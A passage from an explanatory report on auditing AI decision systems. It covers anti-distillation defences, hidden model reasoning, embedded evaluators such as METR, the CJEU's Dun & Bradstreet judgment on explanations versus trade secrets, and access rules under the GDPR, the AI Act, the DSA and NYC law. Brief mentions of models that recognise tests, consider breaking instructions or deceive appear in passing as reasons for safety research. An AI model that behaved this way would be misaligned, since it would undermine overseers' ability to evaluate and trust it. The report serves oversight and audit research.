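The companies therefore look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic lists three signs of distillation: high volume in a few areas, repetitive prompts, and content that is valuable for training. A paired test produces the first two because the auditor sends the same CV repeatedly with only the name changed, and needs thousands of repetitions if the service does not return probabilities. The subject matter differs, since hard programming problems are more useful for distillation than 4,000 verdicts on two CVs. There is no public information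 on how well the detectors distinguish audits from distillation.

### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This reasoning is especially useful for training a copy, so companies now hide it or return only a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports Anthropic's tests of how much a copier gains. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 71.8% for a model trained on summaries.

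Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, specifies that the figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens extracted. It therefore does not measure how good the copies are, and it can include only the distillers that Anthropic has recognised.

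OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes newer defences that combine model training, safeguards on single requests, and detection of coordinated campaigns. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. A new kind of attack could succeed more often than those in the test.

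A copier may also not need the exact reasoning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, although a real copier would keep training the model. They trained copies further with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Copies made from data that services still release improved as much as copies made from full hidden reasoning. OpenAI, however, found that exact reasoning kept its advantage in coding and security tasks after what it calls lightweight reinforcement learning. The amount of further training may explain the difference. If Javaheri and colleagues are right, hiding the reasoning only delays a determined copier.

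Hiding a model's reasoning also takes evidence away from outsiders. O'Shei argues that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong, even though it is not always reliable. A fairness auditor probably loses less than a safety researcher. For example, the recruiter's model might reject a woman and cite a gap in her employment, while its hidden reasoning includes speculation about whether she will have children. The auditor cannot read the speculation, but can send the same CV with a man's name and compare the decisions. A safety researcher may want to know whether a model recognised a test or considered breaking its instructions, and the final answer may not show either.

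These defences may also hinder studies of long conversations. To find out how an early remark affects later answers, a researcher can change the remark and replay the rest. OpenAI's service now drops the protected reasoning that follows an edited message, and developers with new Anthropic accounts cannot edit Claude's earlier context. On OpenAI's service, a replayed conversation would therefore differ from the original in both the changed remark and the missing reasoning. The researcher can avoid this by running both versions from the beginning, many times each.

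### Blocked requests, altered answers and account checks

Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. It charges for blocked requests and sets tighter limits on accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter. At a rate of exactly 0.1%, the 7,012-query audit would lose about seven answers. Even if all seven concerned women, losing them would change the measured gap by no more than about 0.2 percentage points, so the account limits could harm the audit more than the missing answers. The rate is probably higher for studies that ask the model to explain its steps, because such prompts resemble attempts to extract its reasoning.

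Altered answers would be worse for an auditor than refusals, because an auditor can see that a service has refused a query but not that it has changed an answer. The three US agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful for training. If a service mistook an audit for distillation and flipped one in ten yes-or-no answers at random, the auditor would measure a true gap of 20 points as 16. Unlike Meta's staff, who had prepared for searches they expected from regulators, a company could mislead an auditor in this way without intending to and without knowing about the audit.

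The auditor could look for alterations by sending some of the same prompts from an unconnected account. But distillers also spread their prompts over unconnected accounts, so this check makes an audit look more suspicious. Anthropic has strengthened its verification of educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says fraudsters exploited most. University researchers rely on some of these routes. Verification also makes it harder for a journalist to buy queries anonymously. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories and cloud providers, so a researcher wrongly suspected by one company might also come under suspicion at others.

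These are inferences from how the defences work, not reports of failed audits. There is older evidence of a service shutting out an investigator. In January 2024, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and film artist Reid Southen reported that the image service Midjourney had banned Southen after he showed that it could reproduce film scenes, and had banned him again when he opened another account. That dispute was about copyright, not distillation.

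Companies know that the defences can harm honest users. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says in its February 2026 brief *Adversarial Distillation* that it does not want to discourage legitimate uses, and that it is hard to balance this against preventing copying. A company could show the effect on research by publishing how many university accounts it suspended by mistake and how long each appeal took.

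### Terms of service and safe harbours

OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts also forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models. Hartmann and colleagues' audit method trains small language models to imitate the audited model's scores. These small models do one narrow task and would hardly compete with GPT-4.1-mini, but a researcher would have to rely on the company to interpret its terms as allowing them.

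*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes the legal risks to researchers. A company might accuse a researcher of breaking a contract, infringing copyright or getting round its technical controls. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* may have narrowed the computer-crime statute that worried people who collect data to study discrimination, but NTIA notes that it did not end their fears. Several respondents to the agency's consultation proposed a safe harbour, which would protect research into AI risks from such claims.

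In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies voluntarily promise not to take legal action against people who study their models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, or suspend their accounts for this work. An independent body could review disputed cases or decide who qualifies.

Both promises would help an auditor whose queries look like distillation, but they would not ensure that the answers are genuine. To ensure that, a company would also have to exempt approved researchers from altered responses, which requires knowing who they are.

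NTIA discusses a research interface that gives people more access the more the company trusts them. The agency considers vetting necessary because outside access can expose trade secrets and personal data. It also says that access to inputs and outputs may be enough to study unlawful discrimination, whereas studying the dangers of deliberate misuse may require much deeper access. If so, a fairness auditor would need only the lowest tier, with generous query limits and token probabilities.

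The company would recognise every query sent through such an interface, so the auditor would still need a two-source audit, with a smaller sample sent through ordinary accounts. Because a language model's answers vary, the auditor would have to compare overall rates rather than single answers. With 400 answers from each source and an approval rate near 50%, a difference of more than about 7 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The rates could also differ because the service suspected distillation and altered some answers to the ordinary accounts, so the auditor would have to investigate before accusing anyone.

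### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let selected evaluators see far more than a customer can. NTIA cites an early proposal for such access from ARC, the research organisation from which the nonprofit evaluator METR grew. ARC gave the example of the New York Federal Reserve, which places a team inside every major bank in the city.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had received access like an employee's. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company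 equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, a point also made in Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive details.

In mid-November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares these arrangements with what an ordinary account offers.

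| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Researcher with an ordinary account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad access to internal tools and information | An agreed scope for each assessor | Prompts and answers, with the reasoning hidden or summarised |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | The researcher decides, within the terms of service |
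| Redaction | Anthropic can require it, and METR can disclose that it happened | OpenAI can remove confidential information | None |
| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | The researcher, if the company accepts the account |

METR's first weeks at Anthropic showed how much a right to redact can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers advance faster.

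METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing but cannot judge that evidence for themselves. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same material. Readers of a redacted report have to trust the evaluator, whereas anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof without seeing the evidence it hides.

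Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. That removes an obvious conflict of interest. METR still needs a company's consent to do this work, and an evaluator who expects to be invited back may hesitate to publish a harsh report. The right to disclose redactions counters this pressure, because readers will learn when a company suppresses evidence.

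Deep access also creates a new place from which secrets can leak, so an evaluator who can see a company's unpublished methods has to protect them as carefully as the company does. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Few organisations can meet such demands. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, far more than most journalists, civil-rights groups and university departments could raise. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with the AI platform Hugging Face, but its other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.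 Outsiders cannot repeat an assessment that depends on internal documents, but anyone with an account and enough money can repeat a black-box test as long as the service still offers the same model.

These evaluators also cover a narrow range of subjects, and none is mainly a fairness auditor. METR studies autonomous capabilities and the risks of AI that speeds up its own development. SecureBio works on biological risks, Apollo Research tests models for deception, and Transluce and Goodfire study what happens inside models.

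Even a fairness auditor inside Anthropic or OpenAI would see only part of a lending decision. If the imaginary lender used Claude to assess applications, the lender would write the instructions, choose which details to send and set the threshold for approval. To find out whether the lender refuses women more often than men, an auditor would still have to test the lender's service.

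## The Dun & Bradstreet judgment: a right to an explanation against a trade secret

METR and the other evaluators see what the AI companies agree to show them. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person affected by an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved", even if the company objects. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what a company must tell her when it regards that logic as a trade secret.

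### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose from an Austrian mobile operator's refusal to give a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had.

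The agency had sent CK a score and said that the score gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. This score indicated very good credit, yet the assessment behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not explaining the score, or at least by not justifying its failure to explain it. The agency then provided nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, ruled that CK already had enough information. She challenged that ruling before the Vienna Administrative Court.

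That court saw clear signs that the information was false. The agency may have sent CK a different score from the one the operator used, so these signs do not prove that it meant to mislead her. The court also had to consider an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. In 2022 it asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law.

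### What CK would need to check her score

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency gave CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band.

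With these, CK could recalculate her score, but she could not tell whether the agency had used the formula it showed her. Suppose an agency says that it gave a woman 20 points for her age, 10 for her district and 15 for her years at the same address. The total is 45, and the pass mark is 50. In reality, the agency gives 25 points for her age and deducts 5 from every woman's score. The total is again 45, so she cannot detect the false explanation from her own figures. A man with the same age, district and years at his address would score 50 and get the contract, although the disclosed formula would give him 45 too.

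The expert therefore also wanted the agency to provide a list of other people's scores. According to the judgment, the list would cover the six months before and six months after CK's assessment. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the opinion in which the judges' adviser proposed a ruling, describes it as full information on at least 25 comparable people, without anonymisation.

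This would give CK the personal details and credit scores of 25 strangers. Removing their names would offer little protection, because a date of birth and an address often identify someone. The agency could instead give age bands and districts if its formula uses nothing more precise. CK could still do the arithmetic, but she could not confirm that these people existed, so a dishonest agency could invent cases that fit its explanation.

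Who chooses the cases also matters. If a false formula gives the wrong score for 10% of people, 25 randomly chosen cases have a 93% chance of including at least one mismatch. If it is wrong for 2%, the chance is 40%. But the expert wanted the agency to draw up the list, which would let the agency leave out every case that didn't fit the formula. A complete list for the year would prevent this but would expose the data of far more people.

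The list would also threaten the trade secret. Even if the agency never disclosed its formula, the 25 cases and CK's own record could be enough to solve for up to 26 unknown values in it, as in the attacks on paid prediction services.

### What counts as meaningful information

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. It did not adopt the expert's list. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Its main purpose is to let people use their other GDPR rights, including the rights to give their view of an automated decision and to contest it.

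Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement by itself, because most people could not understand either. But a company cannot refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that its model is complicated. CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

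The judges suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna court could decide that it is enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This describes a counterfactual explanation, such as "with three more years at your address, you would have passed".

CK can also demand the profile the operator used, because a score a company generates about someone is personal data. If that profile differs from the score she received, the agency has to explain the difference.

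Richard de la Tour had proposed that the information be complete enough for CK to verify that it was accurate and that the stated method led to the result. The court's answer contains no such test. A false explanation still breaks the law because it does not describe what the company actually did, but a person in CK's position may be unable to discover that it is false. *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, reads the judgment more generously, as requiring information clear enough for people to assess the accuracy and fairness of the processing.

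Richard de la Tour also expected few conflicts with trade secrets, since companies would not have to disclose their algorithms. He was too optimistic about simple models. As the refused loan showed, one exact counterfactual can reveal a whole linear rule, so the explanation the judges suggested can reveal the formula to a competitor, even though they did not require companies to disclose it.

The danger is smaller than on a paid query service. The GDPR entitles CK to an explanation of her own case, at reasonable intervals, but does not let her submit thousands of invented applications. If an agency uses a table that assigns points to different ranges of values, one explanation reveals only a small part of it, and a competitor would have to collect explanations from many customers to reconstruct it.

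### Secrets go to an authority or a court

The EU's trade secrets directive protects information that is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with such information, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps by its holder to keep it secret. Austria's Supreme Court treats algorithms used for profiling as trade secrets.

A scoring model that any customer can copy for a few cents might not meet the first condition. Under the directive, it is also lawful to learn a secret by studying or testing a publicly available product. It is less clear whether this covers querying a hosted model, since the customer never possesses the model. Companies therefore have good reason to forbid copying in their contracts, which also helps show that they took reasonable steps to keep the model secret.

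The Court of Justice ruled that a company that claims a trade secret must give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or the court handling the case. That body weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would contain other people's data. The Court did not decide whether the agency's formula was a trade secret.

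The Austrian rule was incompatible with the GDPR because it decided the outcome in advance for nearly every case, and a member state cannot replace this weighing of interests with a general exclusion. Under the regulation, protecting trade secrets also should not lead a company to refuse all information.

Data protection authorities already have the legal power to demand any information they need, and their staff have a duty of secrecy. An authority could therefore do the checks that CK could not. It could run the agency's formula on her data and compare the result with the score that the operator received. It could then repeat this for other customers it chose itself, without having to show CK their records.

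### Whether an authority can replace the person's own check

This arrangement stops a company from ending a dispute just by claiming a trade secret. It also protects a genuine secret better than full disclosure to every applicant would, because anyone, including a competitor's employee, can apply for a phone contract.

But, as Bird & Bird points out, the judges set no criteria for how authorities should weigh the interests. The firm expects requests for access to become slower and more expensive. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* says the judgment further burdens supervisory authorities. CK had waited more than five years between the Austrian court's decision in her favour and the EU judgment, and the Vienna court still had to decide what the agency had to disclose to her.

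Expertise is another problem, since the Vienna court needed an expert just to determine what information would be useful. Before that, the Federal Administrative Court and the City of Vienna had reached opposite conclusions about the same information, and neither had to inspect a complex model. A large neural network would be much harder to assess than a formula with intervals. An authority can hire experts, but would need them often if companies routinely claimed trade secrets.

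When it referred the case, the Vienna court raised the more basic objection that if only the authority sees the details, CK may be unable to judge whether the explanation is right or to contest the decision effectively. An authority can confirm that the agency applied its formula correctly, but CK may want to argue that the formula itself is unreasonable, for example because it penalises everyone in her district. To argue that, she has to know that her district counted against her. Her right to an explanation should entitle her to know this, though perhaps not how many points she lost.

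Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, warns that weighing the interests in this way could make it harder to hold companies to account. He argues that trade secrets should justify refusing an explanation only in exceptional cases. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge an unfair or wrong decision if they do not know the reasons for it.

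The trade secrets directive contains a possible compromise. In lawsuits over stolen secrets, a court can limit access to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. CK's case was not such a lawsuit, so this rule did not apply directly. But the judgment allows the authority or court to disclose the information in part, and Austria could let an expert of CK's choice inspect the formula under a duty of secrecy. The expert could then test the agency's account for her.

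An explanation of CK's score alone would not show whether the agency treats women worse than men, so audits are still necessary. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) argue that governments should require audits by professional auditors. In their invented example, an auditor tests an insurer with a set of applications and finds that customers in some parts of town get higher prices. The auditor then uses inside access to trace the higher prices to old accident data.

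### Who gets access under other laws

Other laws give access to different people. The table compares the GDPR with the EU's AI Act, the EU's Digital Services Act for online platforms, and New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring software.

| Law | Who gets access | What they can get | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A person subject to an automated decision | An explanation, and secret details if an authority or court allows it | Now |
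| GDPR | Data protection authorities | All information they need for their work | Now |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision that used a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally since August 2026, in practice later |
| AI Act | Market surveillance authorities | Documents and data, and source code as a last resort | From December 2027 for the duties on credit scoring |
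| Digital Services Act | Approved researchers | Internal data from very large platforms | Now |
| Local Law 144 | The public | Selection rates and ratios for each group | Now |

Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR does not. The GDPR right in CK's case applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can be such a decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. If a loan officer weighs the score among several factors, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. Article 86 would still apply, because it covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 matters only where the GDPR does not already give a right to an explanation.

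Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, places the duty to explain on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In CK's case that would be the phone operator, which might not know how the agency calculated the score.

When Article 86 will start to help anyone is less clear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the AI Act, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

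The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules (European Commission, *Article 86*) and duties the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

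The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On a plain reading, an applicant cannot yet use Article 86 against any credit-scoring model. A private lender that introduces its model before December 2027 and keeps the same design could avoid the duty to explain its decisions for years.

Regulators get much deeper access than individuals. Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can examine a high-risk system's documents and training data. They can also demand source code if they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. For a bank's credit model, this authority is normally the national financial regulator.

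The amendment also gives the European Commission's AI Office powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and over AI systems in very large online platforms. The office can inspect premises, order a company to provide access to its systems and explain them, and appoint outside auditors. It can fine a company for giving misleading information, and charge a company that withholds required information up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

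The AI Office must notify the company when it opens an investigation, but the office can use its powers before then. Fines discourage false answers, but the office's auditors would still need known answers or a second source to detect them.

National bodies that enforce equality law can also get information under the AI Act, but they now have to request it through the market surveillance authority. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws. If the documents are not enough to establish whether a system discriminates, they can ask the authority to organise a test.

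Another part of the amendment lets companies process data on race, health and other specially protected characteristics to detect and correct bias, if no other data would work. They must delete these data afterwards and must not let other parties access them. An outside auditor therefore needs another legal basis to receive data on applicants' race. If the auditor has none, the company has to measure unequal treatment by race itself. Sex is not one of these characteristics, so the restriction does not apply to comparisons of men and women.

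Unlike the GDPR and the AI Act, the Digital Services Act lets independent researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study risks such as discrimination. The platform can object that the data would reveal trade secrets, but it has to suggest another way to provide what the researcher needs. A public authority decides, as in CK's case. A researcher studying Meta's scam ads, for example, could ask for a random sample of the ads that users saw. An ordinary lender has no such duty, because it is not a very large platform.

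New York City's law requires the least disclosure about the model. Employers that use automated hiring tools must have them independently audited every year and publish a summary. The summary gives the number of applicants and the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. It also gives the ratio of each group's rate to that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 70% of men and 50% of women, the ratio for women is 0.50/0.70, or 0.71. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

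A few rates a year reveal too little for a competitor to copy the model or for a rejected applicant to learn why the tool rejected her. Readers also have to trust the auditor and the employer's data. Even these summaries can expose an individual applicant's result. An auditor may leave very small groups out of the ratios but still has to publish their size and selection rate. If a group contains one applicant and its selection rate is zero, anyone who knows that she applied can tell that the tool did not select her.
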